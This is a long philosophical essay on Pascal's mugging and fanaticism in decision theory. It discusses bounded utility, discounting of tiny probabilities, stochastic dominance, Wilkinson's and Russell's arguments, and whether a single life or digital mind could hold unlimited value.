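If the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, then s is about X and the expected value is X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A threat to harm 100 people should therefore worry us less than a threat to harm one. The formula depends on the value claimed rather than the number of people, so it also works against a mugger who promises a longer life.

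This result depends mostly on the normal distribution, however. That distribution puts the probability that an action's value is above 10 at less than 1 in 10²³, so it satisfies the tail condition before anyone makes a claim. It also makes the agent reject good evidence. Suppose a careful study estimates an action's value at a million, with a standard error of only 1%. Then s is 10,000, and the formula reduces the estimate to about 0.01.

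GiveWell allows for a log-normal distribution, which gives large values more probability, and applies the same formula to logarithms. The result then depends on how errors grow with the size of the claim. If claims are typically wrong by the same factor whatever their size, and that factor has the same spread as the prior, a claim of X has an expected value of about 1.3 × √X. The mugger can then win by naming a larger number, as in the last column of the table. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore requires larger claims to be less reliable in proportion to their size. That is a reasonable assumption about strangers in alleys, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions than in the formal framework.

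### De Blanc's theorem

One might hope to find a general-purpose prior that satisfies the tail condition without special adjustments. De Blanc's theorem of 2007 rules this out for a broad class of priors. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is a function that takes an act, represented by a whole number, and returns an outcome, also represented by a whole number. The theorem has three premises:

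1. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits her observations so far.
2. These probabilities have a positive, computable lower bound. In other words, some program can take the code for any hypothesis and return a positive number no larger than its probability.
3. Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some computable function that is itself unbounded.

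It follows that the expected utility of any act she hasn't tried is undefined.

To prove this, de Blanc considers what programs return for some untried act. Let B(x) be the largest number returned by any of the first x programs, ignoring those that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a record, we can mechanically write a second program that fits all the agent's observations but gives the untried act an outcome whose utility is at least the record number. Because we write these programs mechanically, premise 2 gives a computable limit on how fast their probabilities can shrink. Infinitely often, B is large enough to offset that shrinkage, so infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1 unit in absolute value, and the sum can't converge.

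A leverage penalty must violate premise 2. If it limits the probability of affecting N people to 100/N, then hypotheses in which N grows as fast as B must have probabilities that shrink as fast. No program can calculate a positive lower bound for those probabilities, because it would need to run each hypothesis to find out how many people it involves, and some of those runs would never finish. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* called the premise a "weird constraint" because it requires a number even for programs that may not describe a meaningful hypothesis. An agent can coherently reject the premise, but she then can't calculate a positive lower bound for every one of her probabilities.

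A penalty on the number of people makes the premise false only for hypotheses that involve many people, so de Blanc's construction can still use hypotheses in which one person's utility grows without limit.

De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to policies for repeated interaction with an environment. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility, but that one could also consider fewer hypotheses or use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility would be unbounded but every expected utility would be finite. Few people, however, value perceptions in this way. The later result assumes that an agent cares only about her perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about how one's family appears rather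 than about the family itself. He thinks the argument may extend to agents who care about more than their perceptions.

### Rival muggers

A common reply to the mugger is that an opposite story is just as likely. Perhaps some other being will save 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you keep your five dollars. If the two stories are equally probable, the enormous numbers cancel and only the five dollars matter.

Yudkowsky objected in his original post that exact cancellation is unlikely, and that any small difference left over would determine the choice. Suppose you think paying has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving N people, and keeping the money has a chance only 10⁻⁵⁰ smaller. Paying then saves 10⁻⁵⁰ × N more people in expectation, which is still enormous if N is 3↑↑↑↑3. The mugger's words are also at least slight evidence for his story. Barrett, who discusses the same reply for infinite payoffs, thinks it would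 be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities balanced exactly in every case.

De Blanc's results also cast doubt on whether there is a total in which the stories could cancel. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the sum can have infinitely many positive and negative terms of size 1 or more. The simplest such sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which appears to be 0 if we pair the terms from the start and 1 if we set the first term aside and pair the rest. Cancellation would work for payoffs of any kind if the probabilities matched, but we have no good reason to expect them to.

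### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the simpler rule of ignoring possibilities whose probability is low enough. Barrett reports that Monton suggested a threshold of one in two quadrillion, and that in the eighteenth century Buffon suggested one in 10,000 and Condorcet one in 144,768. Monton's threshold would narrowly have let Bostrom's Pascal, who gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, ignore the offer, whether it was of happy days, lives saved or infinite bliss. But if Pascal had given the mugger one chance in a quadrillion, he would still have handed over his wallet for a large enough prize.

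The rule needs careful wording, because its result can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a research project has one chance in a thousand of finding a cure that saves a million people. That chance is well above the threshold. But if the cure is equally likely to come on any day in the next ten years, the chance of finding it on any given day is below one in three million. If we count each day's discovery as a separate outcome, we ignore all of them, and the project looks worthless.

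Tail discounting avoids this problem by ignoring a payoff only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The chance of saving at least a million people is one in a thousand however we divide up the days, so the cure counts. With Monton's threshold, a St. Petersburg game that pays in lives is worth about 51 lives, because only the first 51 flips count.

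Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes improbable states becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. Tail discounters can reduce this problem by using ordinary expected value to break ties.

However, tail discounting doesn't always ignore a tiny chance that the agent's own act will succeed. Barrett compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting favors the charity if the threshold is above 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the agent does. The total chance of at least 10²⁷ lives is above the threshold, so that payoff counts. The research adds a billion lives in expectation and wins, although it is no more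 likely to succeed than before.

To avoid this result, Barrett prefers to discount tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. This "difference-making discounting" first subtracts what would happen anyway and applies tail discounting to what is left, so it ignores the research in both cases. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to cyclic preferences. One of Barrett's examples shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose that the threshold is 6%, and that these are the options:

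| Option | Chance of $1,000,000 | Certain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 100% | $0 |
| Medium | 95% | $50 |
| Hot | 90% | $100 |

An agent who has Cold will pay to swap it for Medium, since she ignores the 5% chance of losing a million dollars. She will then pay to swap Medium for Hot for the same reason. But going back to Cold gives her a 10% chance of gaining a million dollars, which she doesn't ignore, so she pays again and ends up with Cold and less money than she started with.

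### Choosing by stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, rejects long shots without setting a threshold in advance. Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, because both have the same chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2.

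Taken alone, this rule seems far too permissive, because it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure how much value it contains apart from her choice. Tarsney shows that this uncertainty can make one option dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't.

His basic example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Neither option dominates when we consider the gamble alone, because doing nothing is better if the gamble fails. But the gamble also affects the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level, such as 100 lives. Winning lifts the total to that level if it would otherwise be at least 98 but less than 100. Losing brings it below 100 if it would otherwise be at least 100 but less than 101. The first range is twice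 as wide, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching 100 unless the agent thinks the second range is at least as probable. If the gamble raises the chance of reaching every level, it dominates doing nothing. This happens if her probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives.

Extreme gambles find it harder to meet this standard. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of some figure, and her probabilities fall exponentially on both sides. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving people:

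| People who might be saved | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance requires almost the same chance as expected value when two lives are at stake, but about 12 times the chance when 2,000 are.

For any given background uncertainty, there is a probability below which an agent need not choose a long shot over saving one life, however large the payoff. This probability is roughly 1 divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of her estimates. If that range is a billion lives wide, she may refuse any long shot with a probability well below 10⁻⁹. This holds whether the payoff is a large number of people, a long life or intense happiness.

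The rule therefore covers payoffs of every kind, but the background must include all of them too. If the universe might contain very long or intense lives as well as many people, its total value is more uncertain, and long shots can become obligatory at lower probabilities. A range of 10³⁰ lives would lower the limit to around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney thinks a billion is too low, partly because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. He says that if dominance turns out to require some bets that look fanatical, we have discovered a better argument for taking them. He says little about infinite universes, but points out that they cause at least as much trouble for expected value.

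Below the limit, the agent may either refuse the mugger or pay him. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Using dominance only as a backup would rank more options but also bring back fanaticism wherever the expected values are finite.

### Barrett's defense of moderation

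Barrett calls the rejection of fanaticism "moderation" and argues that it is no less consistent than fanaticism. He first considers the devil's trades. He accepts that a larger payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability, but only if the probability doesn't become negligible. No single trade seems to make it negligible, because the boundary is vague. Similarly, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

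This explains why it is hard to say which trade to refuse, but doesn't make the result moderate. With a threshold near Monton's, a discounter who values every year equally will accept about 35,000 of the devil's 50,000 trades, which leaves her with about one chance in two quadrillion of surviving the night. Even with Buffon's threshold, she will accept about 9,200. Barrett also concedes that, even with a vague threshold, difference-making discounters can trade down to a negligible chance and then pay to get back what they started with.

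The next argument combines stochastic dominance with separability, the principle that adding the same thing to two options doesn't change which is better. Barrett's illustration has five equally likely states, and the numbers are lives:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
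| Long shot + extra | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + extra | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the extra lives, both options have the same chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives, but in the remaining outcome the long shot gives 1,000 lives and the other option gives 5. The long shot is therefore dominant, and by separability it must also be better without the extra lives. With more states, the same construction works for any probability, however small.

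Barrett replies, following a result of Russell's, that the two principles contradict each other anyway if value is unbounded. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. One ticket yields 2 lives if it lands left and St. Petersburg prizes of 4, 8, 16 and so on if it lands right. Another ticket swaps the two sides. The tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. But suppose we add a copy of the first ticket to each. With probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, two copies of the first ticket yield 4, 8, 16 and so on, while the mixed pair yields 6, 10, 18 and so on. The mixed pair is therefore better, so fanatics can't satisfy both principles either.

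A fanatic could avoid the contradiction by limiting separability to gambles with finitely many prizes. Barrett answers that we had reason to accept separability because distant events we can't affect should not influence our choices. The limited principle lets them do so whenever there is some chance that a gamble with infinitely many prizes is taking place far away. He would rather require only that our ranking of the differences we can make should not depend on what would happen anyway. Difference-making discounting satisfies this principle, but it sometimes violates stochastic dominance. In the table, if the extra lives will exist whatever the agent does, she may choose the sure thing although the long shot gives a better distribution of total lives. This is a serious drawback, since Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that allows such a choice, and Barrett admits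 that some people will find it unacceptable.

Discounters can also follow plans that are certain to lose them money. Suppose the threshold is again 6% and there are two boxes:

| | 5% chance | 5% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

The discounter values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, so she will pay a little to have the safe box. She then learns whether the actual state is one of the two 5% states or the 90% state. If it is one of the 5% states, the risky box has an even chance of containing a million dollars. If it is the 90% state, the risky box contains $20 and the safe box contains $10. Either way, she pays to switch to the risky box, which she could have taken for free at the start.

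Barrett replies that fanatics do even worse. In Russell and Isaacs's story, Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket and loses only $50 on a wasted trip. But a fanatic who has paid a small fee to exchange such a ticket for a slightly better one will give up any finite sum to get the original back once she learns what the new one pays. She can lose money this way only if the gamble has infinitely many prizes, while the discounter can lose money with two boxes. Barrett grants that an agent with bounded utility can avoid both problems.

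## Accepting or permitting the long shot

Capping utility, ignoring small probabilities and choosing by dominance all have awkward consequences, and some philosophers conclude that we should stop trying to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson defends it with arguments that do not presuppose expected value theory, and he thinks the alternatives are harder to believe than fanaticism. He assumes totalism, the theory that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, with no upper limit. Someone who caps how much the number of persons can add to an outcome's value rejects totalism, so she needs to know how much of his case still applies to her.

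He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a reason to doubt snap judgements, but a weaker reason to doubt the judgement of someone who has worked out the odds and still refuses the long shot.

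### Trading probability for payoff

The simplest argument for accepting the long shot is a continuum argument with the same form as the devil's trades. It starts with saving one life for certain, and each trade multiplies the probability of success by 0.999999 in return for vastly more lives saved if it succeeds. After about 21 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

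Wilkinson does not consider this argument decisive. It relies on a premise he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, the claim that there is some small proportional loss of probability that a large enough payoff can always outweigh. He grants that someone with a bounded utility function may deny this.

The premise assumes that value has no ceiling, but it doesn't assume that value is a sum across lives. In the earlier formula, value is average welfare times g(n), which stays below 1,000. Suppose that 10,000 people have an average welfare of 1, and that their number could double at a one-in-a-million risk of an empty world. The larger population adds about 0.045 units and the risk lowers expected value by about 0.001, so the agent accepts. After that, no increase in numbers can add more than about two millionths of a unit, so she refuses any further increase at the same risk. But if the next trade makes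 those 20,000 lives ten times as good at that risk, she gains about 9,000 units and the risk lowers expected value by only about 0.01. She will accept trades like that forever unless welfare also has a limit.

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism cannot treat large and small stakes alike. Under a principle he calls Scale Independence, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. Suppose an agent would give up one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving V lives, but would not give up 1,000 lives at those odds for any payoff. She violates Scale Independence, because she accepts the first trade but refuses it when both the lives given up and the lives she might save are multiplied by 1,000.

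She could avoid this by refusing to give up anything, however trivial, at those odds. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no payoff at the lower one, not even 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lives, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

A cap on persons is meant to ensure that doubling a large population hardly changes its value, so it violates Scale Independence for numbers of people. Wilkinson points out that supporters of average welfare face a similar argument about multiplying periods of bliss instead of lives. An agent who caps only persons can treat large and small amounts of welfare alike, but then she is fanatical about welfare.

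### The Egyptology argument

The complaint about the hermit and the ancient Egyptians has a counterpart for gambles. Russell sets out a version by Beckstead and Thomas, who put the unaffected lives in a distant galaxy. Here is an example with made-up numbers of happy lives:

| | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 1,000 |
| Unaffected lives in Egypt | 1,000 | 0 |
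| Policy X + Egypt | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Policy Y + Egypt | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Policy X is clearly better than policy Y. If lives in ancient Egypt cannot affect which policy is better, X must still be better when we include them. A 99% chance of 1,001,000 lives is therefore better than 1,000 lives for certain. This is one step of the continuum argument, and we can support every other step in the same way. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore say that, at some step, lives in ancient Egypt do affect which policy is better.

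In the last row of the table, 1,000 lives in Egypt are exactly as good as 1,000 lives today. The argument also assumes that the value of lives in one place doesn't depend on how many there are elsewhere. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, notes that this assumption and a few basic ones together imply that value is additive. Someone who limits how much numbers count therefore already rejects this assumption, and expects some choices to depend on what happened in Egypt.

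She cannot answer another version of the argument so easily. Wilkinson asks supporters of average welfare to imagine a gift that everyone will receive whatever the agent does. The gift should not affect which of two gambles is better. If the population is fixed and she maximizes average welfare times g(n), the gift does not change her ranking, but she is fanatical about welfare. If she also limits the value of welfare, her ranking can depend on the size of the gift. Wilkinson thinks this is less damaging than the original objection is to totalists, and it does seem easier to accept, since the gift at least goes to people whose lives are at stake.

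### Research in the Indus Valley

The table relies on the coincidence that uncertainty about Egypt exactly matches uncertainty about the policies. Wilkinson avoids this by using Tarsney's result that uncertainty about value the choice doesn't affect can make a long shot stochastically dominant.

Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number. She is very unsure how much value there was in the Indus Valley civilization of 3300 to 1300 BCE. The middle half of her estimates spans two billion lives' worth of value, and she leaves enough probability for far better and far worse pasts. Consider a level of total value in the middle of that range. Saving one life brings the world up to this level only if it would otherwise fall short by less than one life, which has a probability of about 0.3 in a billion. The long shot does so if the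 world would otherwise fall short and the gamble succeeds, which has a probability of about 0.5 in a billion. If the payoff is large enough, the long shot is more likely to bring the world up to any given level, so it is better.

Now suppose she could learn exactly how much value the valley contained by digging for years. She would then face the same two options, with a known amount of value added to every outcome. If she rejects fanaticism, and known facts about the past don't affect her ranking, she will then judge the long shot no better than saving one life. She knows in advance that she will reach this judgment whatever she finds, but until she has done the research she must judge the long shot better. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and thinks such inconsistency is more absurd than fanaticism.

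An agent with bounded utility can escape, but only by letting known facts about the past affect her ranking. A cap on persons helps in a different way, because uncertainty about how many people lived in the valley can no longer produce enough very good and very bad possibilities. But uncertainty about how well or how long they lived still can, unless she limits those too. (Nobody is unsure by billions of lives about one Bronze Age civilization. Wilkinson concedes a similar point about Egypt, but we know far less about distant galaxies.)

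### Russell's and Goodsell's objections

Russell replies that the general principles behind these arguments conflict with fanaticism. One is separability, which Barrett's pointer example has already shown to conflict with stochastic dominance if value is unbounded. Russell credits the original proof to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and its application to populations to Zachary Goodsell's *A St Petersburg paradox for risky welfare aggregation* (2021).

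The conflict comes from gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which a fanatic prefers to any prize it could pay. Russell uses two such games to turn the Indology objection against the fanatic. Suppose game X pays 2, 4, 8, … lives and game Y pays 3, 5, 9, … lives with the same probabilities, but each game uses its own coin. Y dominates X, so Y is better. But once Y's coin has landed, Y is worth some finite number of lives, and the fanatic thinks X is better than any finite number. So she prefers Y before its coin lands, even though she knows she will prefer X once she sees the result.

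The Indology objection relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection. According to this principle, if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is not better while the question remains open. The two games show that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson can't use both as premises in an argument for fanaticism.

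Weaker principles still support fanaticism. One is separability restricted to gambles with finitely many prizes, which Barrett discussed. Russell also proves that another set of plausible principles implies fanaticism about gains, losses or both. One of these is that a known amount of unaffected value never changes a ranking. An agent with the utility function U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of lives, illustrates the result. Adding k lives to every outcome multiplies every utility by 2⁻ᵏ, so it never changes her ranking. She isn't fanatical about gains but, as we saw, she is fanatical about losses.

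Russell argues that fanaticism has lost much of its appeal as a simple and systematic theory, since fanatics must now restrict their own principles, while theories with bounded utility can keep some of those principles without restriction. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His verdict seems fair, since anyone who leaves value unbounded in any respect, including someone who caps only persons, has to deal with gambles that are better than all their prizes.

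### Wilkinson's narrower principle

In his later paper, Wilkinson agrees that unrestricted separability is false. He replaces it with a principle that applies only when the unaffected part of the world is probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that learning how one turns out doesn't change the probabilities of the other. In the pointer example, the ticket we add to both sides depends on the same pointer as the tickets we are comparing, so the principle doesn't apply and the contradiction disappears. What happened in the Indus Valley is independent of the options, so the argument for fanaticism from background uncertainty still works.

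Wilkinson prefers this to a limit on the number of prizes, which would let present choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game. He also needs an argument for his principle that doesn't support the unrestricted one too. He argues that, whatever the past contained, the agent is comparing the same two options with a constant added to every payoff. If the long shot is better in every such comparison, it should be better overall, because these are all one comparison repeated. This reasoning does not apply to the two St. Petersburg games, because there the fanatic makes different comparisons, first of game X with 3 lives, then with 5, then with 9.

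This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and Wilkinson knows of no remaining conflict between his principles. But he assumes that adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change how gambles compare, and people with bounded utility deny that. His premises also imply more than fanaticism, because combined with stochastic dominance they yield almost every verdict of expected value theory, as he acknowledges. Someone who would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or twelve must therefore reject his premises too, even if she has no view about tiny probabilities.

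### Why Tarsney rejects anti-fanaticism

Someone can reject the arguments for fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, defines anti-fanaticism as a positive claim. In its simplest form, the claim is that for some good and some probability above zero, you prefer having that good for certain to any chance, at that probability or lower, of anything else, however great.

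According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney thinks this definition misses the choices that matter most in practice. Suppose a donation would reduce the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Neither probability is tiny, but the difference is, and people who dislike fanaticism will presumably not want to give it enormous weight either. Tarsney therefore considers General Anti-Fanaticism, which says that for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, making every possible outcome better by that improvement is better than moving that much probability from any outcome to any other, however bad the first and however good the second.

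This general view leads to a cycle of preferences. Here is a small example with four equally likely states, in which the numbers are years of happy life for one person. Suppose the agent would always rather add one year to every outcome than move a 25% probability from one outcome to another. (A realistic threshold would be far lower, but the table would need more states.)

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
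|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A and B both improve on a gamble that gives 0, 3, 2 and 1 years in the four states. A raises the 0 to 4 and leaves the other states unchanged, while B adds a year in every state, so the agent prefers B to A. In the same way, she prefers C to B, D to C and A to D. Her preferences form a cycle, although the four gambles offer the same chances of the same lifespans. With a threshold of one in a million, a similar cycle would have a million steps.

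To avoid such cycles, an anti-fanatic must give up one of Tarsney's other two principles: that there is always a better and a worse outcome, or that getting a better outcome for certain beats getting a worse one for certain. He finds both principles, and the ban on cycles, more plausible than General Anti-Fanaticism. A cap on persons doesn't weaken his argument, because he doesn't assume that value is additive or unbounded. Each additional happy year only has to make an outcome slightly better, even if the total improvement is limited.

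For the same reason, an ordinary bounded utility function does not satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a utopia whose utility is within 10⁻⁹ of a ceiling of 1, and a 10% chance of extinction, with utility 0. Saving a life adds at most 10⁻⁹ in utopia and, say, 10⁻⁸ before extinction, so its expected contribution is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million adds about 10⁻⁸, so the agent prefers that to saving a life. The bound stops her from taking some long shots, but here it leads her to prefer a tiny change in probability to a certain benefit.

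Tarsney describes two theories that come closer to General Anti-Fanaticism. Compact expected utility theory has maximum and minimum utilities that outcomes can reach, so it implies either that some outcome can't be improved or that a guaranteed improvement can be worth nothing. Quantile discounting, a refined way of ignoring small probabilities, leads to cycles like the one above.

### Permissivism

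Tarsney recommends permissivism to people who doubt fanaticism. On this view, rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. A permissivist can leave a long shot and a certain good unranked and choose either. She can also avoid the cycle in the table by treating A, B, C and D as equally good, since they offer the same chances of the same lifespans. Tarsney's own stochastic dominance rule is a form of permissivism. Russell calls its rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because it never implies that taking a very long shot is worse than declining it.

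Permissivism therefore gives less support to the person who refuses to pay the mugger than she may have wanted, because on this view paying is rational too. She also has to take her earlier choices into account when she makes several in a row. Otherwise, she could exchange a certain good for a long shot, and then exchange the long shot for the same good minus a dollar. She would lose a dollar for nothing, although each exchange was between options she didn't rank.

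Russell uses an example to show that unranked options also conflict with Negative Reflection. Suppose someone can't rank a hike against a show, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. The first plan gives her the hike and the sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The second gives her the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first plan is better because it offers the same chances of a hike and a show, plus a chance of a sticker. But however the coin lands, she won't think the first plan gave her the better result. A permissivist therefore faces a version of the problem that Wilkinson raised for his opponents and Russell raised for fanatics.

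### When the jackpot is one long life

Suppose an agent can save one ordinary life for certain or take a one in 10¹⁵ chance of a jackpot for strangers. The views differ in how they treat two kinds of jackpot:

| View | Many ordinary lives | One very long happy life |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism with totalism | Take the chance if there are enough lives | Take the chance if the life is long enough |
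| Low cap on persons, no limit on the value of a life | Decline | Take the chance if the life is long enough |
| Low limits on both | Decline | Decline |
| Permissivism | Either, unless one option dominates | Either, unless one option dominates |

Fanaticism is about amounts of value rather than years, so it requires taking the chance of the long life only if that life can contain unlimited value. A totalist who thinks that value levels off within a life could consistently take long shots for many people and decline them for one person.

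The choice may be different again if the long life would be the agent's own. Monton argues that maximizing expected value does well over a long enough series of gambles, but that a person lives only once and has too few chances for a long shot to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this seems a good reason for someone to decline when only her own life is at stake, but he finds it less convincing in ethics, where many agents make separate choices and even fanatical ones will eventually succeed. If eight billion people each took 10,000 gambles at odds of one in 10¹⁵, the chance of at least one success would be about 8%. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, they would have practically no chance, so Wilkinson's reply would depend on his suggestion that the world may contain infinitely many agents. His defense is weakest for someone like Bostrom's Pascal, who gave up his wallet for a chance of more happy days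 for himself.

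## Can one life hold unlimited value through intensity or length?

A limit on counting persons could not have protected Pascal in Bostrom's mugging, so defenders of such a limit also need to limit the value of a single life. If the welfare in a life is its average intensity multiplied by its length, then both need limits, unless average intensity has to fall as lives get longer. A mildly pleasant life can be worth any amount if it can last long enough, and so can a short life if it can be intense enough.

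### The utility monster

The best-known example of unlimited intensity comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He argued that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom cite Parfit's reply that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human ones. Parfit thought that a very large population would raise the same difficulty, and we can conceive of one.

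A population cap rules out Parfit's substitute for the monster, so it matters again whether the monster itself is possible. Suppose that 10,000 people have a welfare of 1 each, and that value is average welfare times g(n), where g never exceeds 1,000. Their world is worth about 1,000. Adding one monster with a welfare of 10¹⁰ would raise the average to about a million and the world's value to about a billion. A one in 100,000 chance of the world with the monster would be worth about ten times as much as the existing world, even though the two differ by only one person.

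Our trouble imagining such a life is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Someone who has never felt anything worse than a mild headache may be unable to imagine a severe burn.

### Nine ways to benefit more than a human

Shulman and Bostrom argue that conscious machines could be real utility monsters. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways a digital mind might become one. The last column of this table sorts the nine ways by what each increases.

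| Route | What changes | What increases |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Fast, exact copying | Numbers |
| Cost of living | More minds, or more years, for the same income | Numbers or time |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year | Time |
| Hedonic skew | More of life spent at the pleasant end of the human range | Intensity |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures that no human brain can produce | Intensity |
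| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are very easy to satisfy | Intensity |
| Preference strength | Superhumanly strong desires | Intensity |
| Objective goods | More knowledge, achievement or friendship | Intensity or time |
| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than ours | Intensity if larger, numbers if smaller |

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online reader objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human being with the claim that a great many of them together could. The difference is crucial for a population cap, which limits only increases in numbers, though it may not matter much to Shulman and Bostrom, who are interested in how much welfare a given amount of resources can produce.

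Even exact copies of a mind may escape the cap. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether such a copy would be a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, a mugger could offer to run 3↑↑↑3 copies of one happy mind without adding anyone to the population. A defender of the cap would therefore have to count copies separately, even if she thinks they are all the same person.

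On the other hand, several of the nine routes make happy lives cheap without making any life enormously valuable. Hedonic skew moves a mind towards the top of the human range and no further. If a mind's only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, it already has everything it wants, and more resources can't improve its situation. A mugger needs a route with no top. Hedonic range, preference strength, mind scale and some of the objective goods might provide one. (Moral virtue probably wouldn't, since nobody can improve on a perfect record, but it is less clear that knowledge or achievement has a maximum.)

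Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than ours because of their higher moral status. Some philosophers think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. If they are wrong and status has no upper limit, a being with ordinary welfare could have interests of unlimited weight. A ceiling on the value of a life would then have to apply to its welfare multiplied by its status.

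### Is there a most intense experience?

Human pleasures have limits. We stop enjoying food when we are full, and boredom and tolerance gradually reduce our enjoyment of things we repeat. Shulman and Bostrom attribute these limits to evolution, which favored reproduction over happiness. They think a designer could leave them out of a digital mind.

Shulman and Bostrom also explain why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. An engineered mind might feel pleasures as good as the worst torture is bad. This makes it plausible that pleasure could exceed the human range, but only up to the intensity of the worst human pain, which is finite. They say only that experiences further outside our own might be possible.

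A better argument for a ceiling is that a pleasure can't get any stronger once it fills a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a larger mind could be "more conscious", and so contain a greater amount of this maximally intense experience. The same reply applies to the argument that a finite brain has finitely many states, one of which must be the best. That argument gives each brain its own ceiling, but larger brains could have higher ceilings. If the best state of a brain with n neurons had an intensity of √n, or even log n, the ceilings would rise without limit as brains grew, whereas if it had an intensity of 1 − 1/n, they would never exceed 1.

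One could instead measure intensity by the number of levels of pleasure that a mind can tell apart. A mind that distinguishes 50 levels would then have a maximum intensity of 50. But a more discriminating mind would have a higher maximum, so this measure also sets no limit that holds for all minds. The measure is also doubtful because telling more levels apart needn't make a mind's greatest pleasure more intense, just as marking a thermometer in tenths of a degree doesn't let it measure higher temperatures.

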